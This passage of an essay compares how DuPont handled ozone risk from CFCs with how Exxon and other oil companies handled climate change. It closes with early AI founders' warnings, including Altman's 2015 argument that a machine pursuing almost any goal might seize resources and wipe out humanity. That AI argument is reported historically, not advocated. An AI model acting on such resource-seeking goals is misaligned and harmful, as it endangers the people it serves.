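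DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. DuPont concluded that several chemicals could work in principle but would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and take about ten years to develop. It and the other manufacturers stopped the work around 1981. Richard Heckert, who later became DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". That was true as long as the government let customers buy CFCs.

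Evidence and politics both moved toward less concern, so the lull can't show which mattered more to DuPont. The timing slightly favours politics, because DuPont stopped its research into replacements around 1981 and the Academy published its lower estimates over the next two years. But scientists may have been lowering their estimates before then, and DuPont, which funded ozone research, was well placed to hear about it. Stopping the research does suggest that DuPont didn't expect to have to keep its promise soon, since a firm that thought it might have to abandon a major product within a few years would probably have kept looking for a replacement.

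DuPont argued publicly in these years that regulators should wait for more scientific evidence. Its managers could also point out that world production of CFCs had fallen after 1974 and stayed below that year's peak through 1983. If the harm would come slowly and emissions weren't growing, there seemed to be time to find out more.

### The turn of 1986

In May 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had dropped steeply every southern spring since at least 1981. Nobody had predicted losses so large or so fast, and scientists argued about whether industrial chlorine or some natural process had caused them. Newspapers called it the ozone hole, a phrase that alarmed the public more than percentages did. Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole a political trigger, even if it wasn't a scientific one. By the spring of 1986, environmental groups were demanding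 immediate cuts in CFCs, and EPA officials said that only an 85 percent reduction would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began reviewing the danger CFCs posed to the ozone layer. Joe Steed was environmental manager of the division that made Freon, DuPont's brand of CFCs, and Mack McFarland was an atmospheric scientist DuPont had hired from a government agency in 1983. They used models and assumptions much like those in a 1985 report by the World Meteorological Organization, but they also looked at sales. Refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the lost aerosol business, and DuPont expected production to keep growing by several percent a year. Steed and McFarland found that nearly every scenario with such growth led to significant ozone loss. They concluded that production should stay at its existing level,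 and senior management agreed.

DuPont set out its new position in a statement of 26 September 1986, signed by Joseph Glas, the head of the Freon division. He wrote that the models predicted significant ozone loss if emissions rose to between three and five times their current level. Emissions would triple in about 23 years if they grew 5 percent a year, but would never reach that level without growth. DuPont's estimate of the risk had therefore risen largely because its customers were buying more, with little change in what the company thought about the atmosphere.

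Glas still denied that there was any immediate hazard, and cited measurements showing no lasting change in the world's total ozone over twenty years. He didn't mention the Antarctic hole or say that the science had become clearer. He wrote that it might take decades to settle the main questions, and that it would therefore "be prudent to limit worldwide emissions of CFCs" in the meantime. He was now arguing for limits on the basis of the scientific uncertainty that had been DuPont's reason for waiting. His statement counts as a warning, though a mild one, because he said that continued growth in a DuPont product could do serious damage.

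Politics had changed as well. Steed and the director of the Alliance both believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont waited until the Alliance had announced its support for international controls before revealing its own change of policy. So political pressure, the production figures and DuPont's own risk estimate all changed within the same few months. Competition had changed less, but the aerosol ban still influenced the kind of rule DuPont asked for. DuPont had lost business under that ban, which did not apply to its European competitors, so a worldwide limit was much better for it than another national one.

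DuPont wanted a limit on CFC growth. The Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the European Community signed in September 1987, went further and required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by 1998. DuPont's officials had favoured a transition of twenty or thirty years, while the EPA proposed ten. Maxwell and Briscoe say that DuPont ultimately supported the treaty as a milder alternative to strict American regulation. But Edward Parson, a law professor who wrote a standard history of the negotiations, recalls in a reply printed in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011) that DuPont and other American firms "screamed bloody murder" that they had never agreed to a 50 percent cut.

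### Three weeks in March 1988

In February 1988, three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Heckert, by then chairman, refused in a letter of 4 March. He repeated the company's old promise to stop if CFCs threatened health, but wrote that scientific evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a scientific review led by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by as much as 6 percent in winter. A few months earlier, aircraft measurements over Antarctica had linked the ozone hole there to chlorine. The older models had predicted losses in the distant future, so a measurable loss over populated countries was a shock. McFarland was the only industry scientist on the panel. Once its findings were public, he and Steed advised the head of the Freon division that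 CFC production had to end almost entirely. Senior management agreed within a week, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

This reversal is the best evidence that DuPont responded to the science. It came only twenty days after the refusal, and the government, the competitors and the price of CFCs were much the same on both dates. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that the EPA's head first called for a complete phase-out that September, six months after DuPont, so DuPont was not just accepting what regulators had already decided.

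Evidence can also change a firm's policy by changing what the firm expects from the government. DuPont's officials realised that the panel's findings would soon lead to faster regulation. The vice-president for external affairs argued that another producer would announce a phase-out if DuPont didn't, and DuPont wanted to be first and get most of the credit. Falkner points out that the panel's report was not conclusive and did not require any particular response. Most companies that used CFCs still thought the treaty's 50 percent cut was a reasonable compromise. The panel's findings explain why DuPont acted in March, but not why it went further than others who had read them.

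The decision also carried some risk. DuPont had no replacement ready for the main uses of CFCs, and its officials told reporters that one was at least five years away. Steed said that a promising substitute for a solvent used in electronics had recently proved highly toxic to laboratory animals in safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont put more than $30 million into substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, the largest such effort of any company. Such spending is more convincing than a statement, but it does not show whether a firm is honouring a promise or trying to win a new market.

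### Asking for faster rules, and what it cost

After DuPont announced the phase-out, it still wanted to choose the pace. In January 1990 it testified that bringing the end of CFCs forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", in a passage the Cry Wolf Project has preserved. But in October 1991 it announced that it would stop making them by 1996. That year its executives also urged the EPA to speed up the official timetable, and in 1992 President George H. W. Bush moved the American deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995.

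Between those two dates, the United Nations Environment Program and the World Meteorological Organization found that ozone was disappearing faster than expected. DuPont gave this as its reason for speeding up the phase-out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). But DuPont's commercial position had changed too. In 1989 it had said it would start commercial production of HFC-134a, a refrigerant without chlorine, by the end of 1990, several months before ICI expected to open its first plant. A company with new factories for a substitute gains from an early end to the old product. Maxwell and Briscoe note that DuPont, which used to stress the uncertainties, now stressed the danger of delay.

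The new rules didn't turn out quite as DuPont had hoped. Congress put a windfall profits tax on CFCs, which took part of the extra money producers could earn as supplies became scarce. DuPont had planned to meet up to 40 percent of future demand with HCFCs, close relatives of CFCs that do less damage to ozone. But in the Clean Air Act of 1990, Congress limited HCFCs, required their production to end by 2030, and set an eventual ban on HCFC-22, then the most widely used substitute.

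Customers also disappointed DuPont. Electronics companies cleaned their circuit boards with CFC-113, the most profitable of the CFCs that DuPont still sold. They switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned the process so that boards needed no cleaning, without waiting for DuPont to find a substitute. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Most other users eventually found alternatives to fluorinated gases too. Andersen and colleagues estimate that only 15 percent of former uses had switched to fluorinated gases such as HFCs by 2017.

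During the fight over HCFCs in 1990 and 1991, DuPont stressed the dangers of CFCs, which it was abandoning, while telling Congress that HCFCs were indispensable and that even the possibility of regulating them would discourage investment. The evidence on the two products differed, although the contrast in DuPont's statements looks self-interested. DuPont insisted, for instance, that HCFC-123 had less than 2 percent of the ozone-depleting power of a common CFC. Without HCFCs to buy, customers might also have kept using CFCs for longer. By 1991 DuPont had accepted limits on the most harmful HCFCs.

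### Profit or science

People on each side could quote Glas. His children were delighted when he told them about the phase-out. *Making of the Ozone Hole* (Abbotts 1990) recounts that he told the *New York Times* he knew he was doing something important "and it felt good". Greenpeace quotes him elsewhere as saying that with 70 percent of a $3 billion business about to disappear under regulation, "there is a tremendous market potential". He may well have meant both, which would make him both a "Baptist" and a "bootlegger" in Yandle's terms, someone who supports regulation on moral grounds and also stands to profit from it.

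Maxwell and Briscoe think that the market potential of substitutes mattered most, along with the political effect of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. The two main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, and DuPont had to give its large customers big discounts. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. At five times the price, DuPont could lose 80 percent of its volume and still bring in the same revenue. The substitutes cost more to make, but they also required difficult chemistry and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep small producers out. Most customers could afford the higher price, because refrigerant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But nobody would pay it while cheap CFCs were on sale, so DuPont needed governments to take CFCs off the market. This strategy is close to raising rivals' costs,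 although the other large chemical companies also stood to gain, and the main losers were small producers, especially in developing countries.

DuPont has always said that it followed the science. One of its officials told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects of the 1988 decision in the week it was made. McFarland (2007), in *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D*, told another committee that DuPont had acted "voluntarily and unilaterally", more than two years before governments agreed on a phase-out. These are the company's own recollections of a decision it had good reason to be proud of. Managers may also have had no need to discuss the finances that week, because they had already studied them in 1986.

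Parson rejects one popular version of the profit story, in which DuPont secretly found a good substitute and then supported a treaty to make money from it. He says that DuPont did no further research between about 1980 and 1986, and that in 1986 it told an EPA workshop exactly what it had said in 1979. The important advances came after March 1988. He traces the story of a secret breakthrough to a 1993 article whose writers had interviewed executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival, and believed what they heard. Parson doesn't name the article, but his description fits one that Maxwell wrote with another colleague, Sanford Weiner. Maxwell made a more modest claim in 1997, when he and Briscoe wrote only that European producers feared a breakthrough and that DuPont had made "limited" progress.

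Patent records support Parson. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, counted the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 possible CFC substitutes. Both counts were low until 1987 and then climbed steeply. Relative to other industrial chemicals with similar uses but no connection to ozone, patents rose by about 400 percent and articles by about 500 percent. A second method gave smaller increases of about 135 and 180 percent. Dugoua found that the rise was gradual. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, patents should have jumped as soon as countries signed the treaty, because each company would have rushed to file before a competitor did.

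Some evidence suggests that DuPont already had a substitute when it changed its position. According to Dialogue Earth, it had picked out HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. But chemists had known of most of the possible substitutes for decades. The hard part was making them cheaply in bulk, testing whether they were poisonous, and redesigning the equipment that would use them. *Lost in ozone again* (2011) reproduces a reply in which the policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. objects that if DuPont started only in 1986 and had workable substitutes within three years, the problem must have been technically trivial. He may be right that it was easier than it looked, but that wouldn't mean DuPont had a workable substitute when it changed its position.

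Parson's evidence rules out the secret breakthrough, but a firm can want a new market before it has a finished product if it thinks it will develop one first, and DuPont had good reason to think so. DuPont's behaviour in 1987 is a bigger problem for Maxwell and Briscoe. If it wanted governments to create a market for substitutes, it should have welcomed a 50 percent cut, but by Parson's account it protested loudly. Maxwell and Briscoe could reply that DuPont wanted a slow, orderly transition, and that even a freeze would have pushed customers towards substitutes in the end. That is possible, but their theory is hard to test if it predicts both support for limits and resistance to them.

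CFCs brought in only 2 percent of DuPont's revenue in 1987, at below-average margins. DuPont could afford to give them up, so it needed less evidence to persuade it than a company that depended on CFCs would have. The prospect of selling substitutes lowered the cost further. Profit therefore seems to explain why DuPont was willing to act at all, while the new evidence explains fairly well why it acted in March 1988. In 1986 the threat of regulation was probably at least as important as either. The profit motive looks strongest in the push of 1991, because DuPont had substitutes to sell by then.

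### The European producers

European companies had access to the same research as DuPont but for several years said different things about it. According to Andersen and colleagues, ICI was sceptical and obstructive, and slow to accept the science even after the treaty. In 1987 the European producers reluctantly agreed to limit world production, but only at a level that allowed some growth. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. These companies had not lost their aerosol business, and they suspected that DuPont had changed sides because it was ahead on substitutes.

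Hoechst, the largest CFC producer in Germany, declared its support for an eventual phase-out in December 1988, after a parliamentary commission had called for a 95 percent cut. The following April it set itself a deadline of 1995, five years earlier than DuPont's target at the time. Greenpeace had been campaigning against Hoechst, but its protests peaked in the summer of 1989, after the decision. Like DuPont, Hoechst had little to lose, since CFCs made up about 0.5 percent of its sales and it was already moving from cheap bulk chemicals to more profitable specialty chemicals.

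So published evidence alone did not determine what a producer said. The Europeans may still have been sincere. DuPont employed an atmospheric scientist who sat on the most important review panel, and managers at a firm without one may have believed the danger was smaller.

That explanation works less well for HCFCs, on which the two sides switched positions. In the 1980s the Americans had wanted the stricter treaty and the British had resisted it. But ICI invested in HFCs, which contain no chlorine, and told the British government that an early switch to them was feasible. DuPont and Atochem had expanded their production of HCFCs. When countries met in Copenhagen in 1992 to tighten the treaty, most European governments wanted to phase out HCFCs early, while the United States, with French support, won permission to use them in the air conditioners of large buildings until 2030.

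## Exxon and other oil companies on climate change, 1971 to now

CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, but oil and gas bring in most of an oil company's earnings. Burning them releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat in the atmosphere. By the early 1980s, scientists at Exxon understood this about as well as anyone, and their forecasts never became reassuring. Yet in public, most oil companies went from silence to casting doubt on the science, and then to accepting it and promising to cut emissions. Since 2023, several have weakened those promises.

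### Warnings from Total and Shell

In 1971 the French oil company Total published an article on air pollution and climate in its magazine, *Total Information*. Its author, François Durand-Dastès, was an academic geographer whom Total had asked to contribute, according to Géographie-cités' *An interview with François Durand-Dastès, geographer and climatologist*. He wrote that if people kept burning coal and oil at the same rate, carbon dioxide would reach 400 parts per million around 2010. It reached that level in 2015. He thought the planet might warm by 1 to 1.5°C, which could melt part of the polar ice and raise the sea, and he wrote that "the catastrophic consequences are easy to imagine".

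The article barely counts as a warning by Total, because an outsider wrote it and the magazine's 6,000 or so copies went mostly to executives, employees and business partners. Total's chief executive wrote a foreword to the issue, but he seems to have been more concerned with public criticism of large industries. In a booklet published that same year, the French oil industry's business council conceded a slight warming by the end of the century, but called the human effect "very controversial" because dust and clouds might cancel it out.

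In *Early warnings and emerging accountability*, Bonneuil, Choquet and Franta (2021) found no mention of climate change from 1972 to 1988 in the magazines of Total or of Elf, a French rival that Total later absorbed, although a World Climate Conference met in Geneva in 1979 and *Le Monde* covered it. Total moved into coal during this period, as most big oil companies did after the oil shock of 1973. Bonneuil and his colleagues couldn't establish whether Total's managers still discussed climate change among themselves.

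Shell's warning was much clearer. In 1991 it released *Climate of Concern*, a 28-minute film for the public, including schools and universities. The narrator described floods, famines and refugees in a warmer world, and said a broad consensus of scientists took the danger seriously. But until 1998 Shell also belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby that disputed the science. The company kept investing heavily in oil, and the film was largely forgotten until journalists found a copy in 2017.

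Neither Total nor Shell retracted its warning, but Total stopped talking about climate change, and Shell helped fund a lobby group that contradicted Shell's own film.

### What Exxon's scientists expected

Exxon, then the largest American oil company, began serious research on carbon dioxide in the late 1970s, partly for political reasons. In 1978, staff who wanted a scientific team told managers that the work would have "great public relations value". Two years later, Exxon's communications planners pointed out that governments might one day limit the burning of fossil fuels. To have any influence over such a decision, the company needed research that outsiders would respect.

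Exxon's research arm ran three large projects between about 1979 and 1982 and then dropped them. Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, attribute this to budget cuts. Oil prices were falling from their 1981 peak, which probably explains the cuts better than any change of mind about the climate. Exxon also continued its cheaper work, mainly computer modelling with academics. In 1986 it hired the scientist Haroon Kheshgi, who later co-authored 52 of the 72 peer-reviewed publications that Supran and Oreskes examined.

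In a confidential 1982 briefing, Exxon staff estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1°C. They mentioned "potentially catastrophic" events, such as the melting of an Antarctic ice sheet, which could raise the sea by five metres and flood Florida and Washington. They also wrote that there was no unambiguous evidence of warming yet, and that there was unlikely to be any before 1995.

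In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked how accurate the company's forecasts were. They found 16 temperature projections in seven internal memos and five published papers written between 1977 and 2003. Exxon's scientists produced 12 of the projections with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic partners. The other four came from outside researchers.

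"Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections" compared 16 projections with measured temperatures, in most cases up to 2019. A projection passed if its predicted rate of warming matched the actual rate within the margin of uncertainty. Ten passed, two predicted too much warming and four predicted too little. A second test allowed for the fact that a forecaster can get the physics right but misjudge how much carbon dioxide people will emit, and 12 of the 16 passed. Some documents contained high, low and central versions of one forecast. With each graph or table counted only once, 10 of 12 passed the first test and 9 of 12 the second. The pass rate therefore ranges from 63 to 83 percent, depending on the method.

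The 16 projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, and 18 academic and government projections from about the same period averaged 0.19°C. Supran and colleagues also calculated a "skill score", on which 100 percent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming the temperature will stay the same. Exxon's own models averaged 72 percent on the rate of warming. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

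The pass rates make vague forecasts look better than they are, since a projection with a wide margin of error is more likely to pass. The skill scores are a better guide because they measure how far off a forecast was. Nobody at Exxon in 1982 could have known that the forecasts would prove accurate, but managers could know that their scientists agreed with those outside the company and that none of them expected the warming not to happen.

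Exxon's chief executives later cast doubt on climate models, though the company had used them itself. In 1982 it projected that warming would be 1.3°C greater at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide than at 450. In 2015 Rex Tillerson, then chief executive, said that nobody really knew how the effects of those two levels would differ, "because the models simply are not that good".

### How private concern became public doubt

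In 1984 Exxon's staff shared their concerns about global warming with other oil companies at a Houston meeting of IPIECA, the international oil industry's environmental association. Bernard Tramier, Elf's environmental director, told Bonneuil and colleagues that he realised at the meeting how serious the problem was. In early 1986 he reported to Elf's executive committee that every model predicted warming, though not how much. People were already talking about taxing fossil fuels, he wrote, so the industry would have to "prepare to defend itself".

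Tramier's report shows that he had become more worried about the danger and had concluded that his company should protect itself rather than warn anyone. In terms of the earlier example, *p* had risen, but so had *L*, the loss the firm could expect from a warning.

The companies broke their silence at about the time governments began to discuss limits on emissions. In June 1988 an intergovernmental conference in Toronto called for a 20 percent cut. That year an Exxon memo set out a plan to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science, and IPIECA created a climate working group at a meeting in Total's Paris headquarters. The group's chairman, Duane LeVine of Exxon, advised member companies to stress the gaps in the science, the need for more research and the cost of action. He also wanted them to promote environmental policies that wouldn't threaten their main business.

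The French companies took his advice. Shortly before the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, Total's environmental director wrote in the company magazine that there was "no certainty about the impact of human activities". The companies worried most about a European tax on energy and carbon, which the European Commission had proposed in October 1991. *The Economist* called the campaign against it "the most ferocious lobbying ever seen in Brussels". In May 1992 the Commission made the tax conditional on similar ones in the United States and Japan, and European industry ministers then blocked it. When a weaker version appeared in 1994, Elf's managers estimated that it would cost the company about 4 billion francs a year.

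Francis Girault, Elf's head of strategy, seems to have opposed an expensive tax first and then looked for science to support his position, although an oil executive in 1992 could honestly have thought the evidence too weak to justify such a tax. It was reasonable then to say that scientists had not yet detected human-caused warming. In March 1993 Girault proposed to Elf's board that the company spread the idea that scientists had doubts, and support "renowned scientists" who could help it in the debate. Tramier recalled that Girault needed arguments against a tax, and "so he relied on those that said the climate problem was not serious".

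Tramier, a former Elf manager, gave these interviews almost thirty years later, and his description of Elf as a follower of Exxon shifts blame away from his former employer. The written reports from 1986 and 1993 are stronger evidence, and they suggest that Elf had its own reasons to promote doubt, even if Exxon provided the strategy.

### What newspaper readers saw

In 2015 journalists reported on Exxon's old memos. ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999, accused the journalists of picking quotations unfairly. It published some of the memos and invited the public to "read all of these documents and make up your own mind".

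Supran and Oreskes took up the invitation and collected 187 documents: 32 internal ones, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications such as speeches and company pamphlets, and 36 advertorials (paid advertisements written like opinion articles) from the *New York Times*. Mobil ran an advertorial on the *Times*'s opinion page every Thursday for almost thirty years, at a discounted price of about $31,000 each in 2016 dollars.

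For each document, the two researchers recorded whether its writers accepted or doubted that climate change was real and caused by people, and whether they thought it serious. They also recorded any doubts that anyone could solve it at a reasonable cost. One researcher coded all the documents. As a check, both independently coded a random sample of 36, and they reached the same overall verdict on whether climate change was real and caused by people 89 percent of the time.

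Since doubt can be good science, they treated doubt that the world was warming as reasonable until 1990, and doubt that people were the cause as reasonable until 1995. Those were the years in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on the subject, first reached each conclusion.

For their 2020 *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977-2014)'*, Supran and Oreskes and eight assistants went through 1,448 advertisements to find advertorials the pair had missed. The table gives the updated results for positions on whether people cause global warming.

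| Documents | Took a position | Of these, acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | 20 of 32 | 16 (80%) |
| Peer-reviewed | 47 of 72 | 39 (83%) |
| Other publications | 35 of 47 | 23 (66%) |
| Advertorials, 1989–2004 | 39 of 457 | 8 (21%) |

Of the 39 advertorials that took a position, 28 (72 percent) expressed doubt. The figure in the original study was 81 percent, so the new material slightly reduced the contrast, which is still very large.

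The figure for internal documents needs more caution because it depends heavily on the rule about reasonable doubt. Without the rule, only 3 of 18 internal documents simply acknowledge human-caused warming, while 11 are mixed and 4 express doubt. On a plain reading of the memos, Exxon's staff expected warming and also dwelt on what they didn't know, but the advertorials mostly told readers only about the uncertainty.

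The internal documents also can't show what managers privately thought while the advertorials were running, because nearly all the documents are from before 1990 and the advertorials begin in 1989. The peer-reviewed papers make a better comparison because they cover the same years as the advertorials. Kheshgi contributed to the chapter of the IPCC's 1995 report that found a "discernible human influence on global climate". In 1997 alone, Mobil ran nine advertorials that cast doubt on that finding. In one, Mobil urged, "Let's not rush to a decision at Kyoto," where governments were due to negotiate binding cuts in emissions that December.

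At least one advertorial misused a scientist's data. In 2000 ExxonMobil printed a graph of past temperatures to argue that climate science was unsettled. Lloyd Keigwin, the oceanographer whose work it came from, called this "very misleading" because he had reconstructed temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, not across the whole planet.

Supran and Oreskes say that Exxon didn't hide its research and that its scientists contributed to the field. But they estimate that a typical paper had tens or hundreds of readers, while millions could see an advertorial. Exxon told different audiences different things at about the same time, which suggests that something other than its own scientific evidence shaped the advertorials.

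### Exxon or Mobil?

That conclusion depends on one company having written both the papers and the advertorials. Swarup (2020), a vice-president of ExxonMobil, argued in *Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* that the study obscured the fact that Exxon and Mobil had been separate companies, which made its conclusion invalid. Before the merger, Exxon did most of the research and Mobil bought the advertorials, so a disagreement between the two doesn't necessarily mean that either company contradicted itself. Swarup also complained that the study covered less than 3 percent of the advertorials in the *New York Times*.

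Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, easily answered the second complaint, since most of the advertorials had nothing to do with climate change. In response to the first, they pointed out that they had always named the company behind each advertorial, and argued that ExxonMobil had inherited responsibility for both its predecessors. That argument may be right legally and morally, but it doesn't help explain why either company said what it did.

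From 2000 to 2004, after Exxon and Mobil had merged, 12 of the 16 ExxonMobil advertorials that took a position on climate change still expressed doubt. A single company was then publishing both the research papers and the advertorials. Exxon had also promoted doubt in its own name before the merger, describing the human effect on climate as an "unproven theory" in a 1996 publication.

Mobil was well informed about climate change. In a 1983 status report, its staff wrote that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide might warm the world by 3 to 6°F and raise sea levels by 15 to 20 feet. They also wrote that public concern could lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. In 1995 Mobil helped write a primer for the Global Climate Coalition that rejected climate sceptics' theories as unconvincing.

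Swarup was right that Exxon's memos and Mobil's advertorials of the 1990s should not be treated as the work of one company. But the later advertorials contradicted what the company running them knew, and Mobil's earlier ones also contradicted what Mobil itself knew.

Each side also questioned the other's independence. Supran and Oreskes pointed out that Swarup relied on a critical review by Kimberly Neuendorf, a specialist in content analysis, without mentioning that ExxonMobil had paid her for it. Supran and Oreskes have given expert help in some of the lawsuits against oil companies. But their coding is open to inspection, and they say Swarup didn't dispute their findings on any of the original 187 documents.

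### Accepting the science

BP was the first of the largest oil companies to change sides. In May 1997 its chief executive, John Browne, said in a speech at Stanford University that companies should consider acting once they could no longer rule out a link between emissions and climate change, rather than wait for proof. BP had already left the Global Climate Coalition, and Shell left in 1998. A senior Shell employee later said Shell had feared ending up like the tobacco industry, "trapped in all their lies".

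Elf changed its position in November 1997, a few weeks before the Kyoto conference. It promised to cut its emissions by 15 percent from 1990 levels by 2010. Tramier had told the chief executive that this wouldn't be expensive. Cutting a ton of carbon dioxide cost Elf 30 francs in Guinea, compared with 230 in France, so it could start with its least efficient plants abroad. The promise covered only Elf's operations, not the oil it sold, although most of oil's emissions come from customers burning it.

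New evidence may have contributed to these changes, since the IPCC had reported a human influence on the climate less than two years before Browne's speech. But Exxon and Mobil had the same report, and one of Exxon's scientists had worked on it. The companies' political situations differed more. Bonneuil and colleagues argue that denial was starting to hurt oil companies in Europe, where scientists and campaigners were watching them closely. They add that oil companies had less to lose by accepting the science after the carbon tax was defeated. An oil company that conceded the science in 1992 would have weakened its case against a tax, but by 1997 there was no such tax to fight.

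ExxonMobil changed its public position later and by less. In 2005 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, was still saying that sunspots and the Earth's wobble affected the climate, and that nobody had shown humans to be responsible. Rex Tillerson replaced him in 2006, and the company's advertorials changed at around the same time. From 2005 onwards, 15 advertorials accepted human-caused warming, but 14 of these did so only by implication, usually by discussing how to reduce emissions. Thirteen of the 15 used the word "risk". Supran and Oreskes (2021) found in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* that the company relied in public on this word and on talk of consumers' "demand" for energy.

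The word "risk" let ExxonMobil sound responsible without saying what caused the danger or how large it was. In a 2007 advertorial, the company wrote that, despite the uncertainties, it was "prudent to develop and implement strategies that address the risks". DuPont had made almost the same argument in 1986, but then asked for a worldwide limit on its own product, which ExxonMobil did not do.

In 2009 Tillerson publicly supported a carbon tax, which would have cost ExxonMobil money, but this was fairly safe because Congress was unlikely to pass one. In 2021 Greenpeace secretly recorded an ExxonMobil lobbyist saying that such a tax wouldn't happen and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. Darren Woods, Tillerson's successor as chief executive, replied that these comments didn't represent the company's position.

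### Net-zero pledges and the retreat from them

In 2020 BP, Shell and Total each announced a goal of net-zero emissions by 2050, meaning they would remove or offset as much greenhouse gas as they were still responsible for. BP went furthest, saying in August 2020 that it would produce 40 percent less oil and gas in 2030 than in 2019. In January 2022 ExxonMobil set a narrower goal, which covered emissions from its own operations but not from the fuel its customers burned.

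A pledge to sell less of a product, if kept, is stronger evidence of concern than a warning about it, but BP didn't keep its pledge. In February 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices and oil profits, BP lowered its planned production cut from 40 to 25 percent. In February 2025 it dropped the cut altogether, planned to increase production, and reduced its planned spending on cleaner energy by more than $5 billion a year. Its chief executive at the time, Murray Auchincloss, said that BP had gone too far, too fast. Shell kept its goal for 2050 but in 2024 weakened one of its targets for 2030 and abandoned one for 2035. In December 2025 ExxonMobil reduced its planned spending on lower-emission projects by 2030 from up to $30 billion to about $20 billion.

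The companies gave commercial reasons for these changes. Oil and gas were earning more than wind and solar power, and investors valued BP and Shell less highly than their American rivals. Politics may also have made the retreat easier, particularly after Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. The evidence for climate change had not weakened, and 2024 was the hottest year on record.

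This retreat also differed from the campaign of the 1990s. BP and Shell kept acknowledging the danger rather than going back to disputing the science, but they planned to do less about it. Someone who followed only their statements about climate science would have missed the change.

### Why oil companies didn't follow DuPont

Politics and commercial interest fit the timing of most of these swings much better than new evidence does. The companies were silent while scientists were becoming more certain, and they began to express doubt when governments proposed limits. Mobil expressed doubt most often in 1997, the year of the Kyoto Protocol. If Exxon's scientists had become less worried in the late 1980s, that could explain the campaign, but their forecasts and papers give no sign of it.

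The managers' own risk estimates are harder to rule out as a cause. Executives don't have to believe their scientists, and Raymond may have sincerely thought the models were worthless. But it would be a strange coincidence if managers at several companies had privately become more sceptical just as taxes and emission limits came up for discussion. Tramier thought the danger was real, while Girault, at the same company, looked for scientists who would play it down, yet both wanted to protect the company from a tax.

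DuPont's managers also wanted to protect their company, but they could do it by giving up a minor product and selling more expensive substitutes for it. Oil companies couldn't do the same, because other companies were at least as good at making the main alternatives to fossil fuels, which were nuclear power and, later, wind, solar power and batteries. Wind and sunlight are also free, so the owner of a wind farm has no fuel to buy each year, while the owner of a refrigeration plant has to keep buying refrigerant.

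Customers would also have been less willing to pay. Few people think about the price of refrigerant, but fuel is a large part of the cost of driving or heating a house, so voters notice when its price goes up. And an oil company owns reserves that lose their value if nobody may burn them. In a 1979 study, Exxon staff concluded that limiting carbon dioxide could leave much of the world's coal, and possibly other fossil fuels, in the ground. Supran and Oreskes found 24 company documents that mentioned this problem, but no advertorials that did.

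The industry's closest thing to a substitute was natural gas, which emits about half as much carbon dioxide as coal when burned in a power station. LeVine's working group discussed replacing coal with gas as early as 1990. Gas was to coal roughly what HCFCs were to CFCs, a less harmful product that the same companies could sell. But gas mostly replaced coal, so an oil company could recommend it as a climate policy without criticizing oil.

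## AI developers' warnings from 2015 to the end of 2023

The founders of several frontier AI developers thought AI could be catastrophic before they had a product to sell, and some gave this as a reason for starting a company. DuPont and Exxon, by contrast, had sold CFCs and oil for decades before their scientists began to worry about them.

Sam Altman was running Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, when he published *Machine intelligence, part 1* on his blog in early 2015. He called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He argued that a machine with almost any goal might need resources that people were using, and might wipe them out without hating them, much as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands. In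 a second post he asked governments to regulate the technology.

According to *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015), Altman told a conference in June 2015 that AI would probably end the world, but that "there'll be great companies" before then. He also said that if he were President Obama, he might spend $100 billion on AI safety research. Altman didn't have an AI firm yet, so this wasn't a firm's warning, but six months later he and Elon Musk announced OpenAI. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had told an interviewer in 2011 that he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century. Neither man thought the danger was a reason to stay out of the business.

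OpenAI at first proposed to make AI safer by sharing it widely. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) mocked the idea with a story in which a country's elites try to stop anyone from monopolising atomic weapons by sending every household instructions for building one, and the world is destroyed within a week. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, OpenAI still said it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly.

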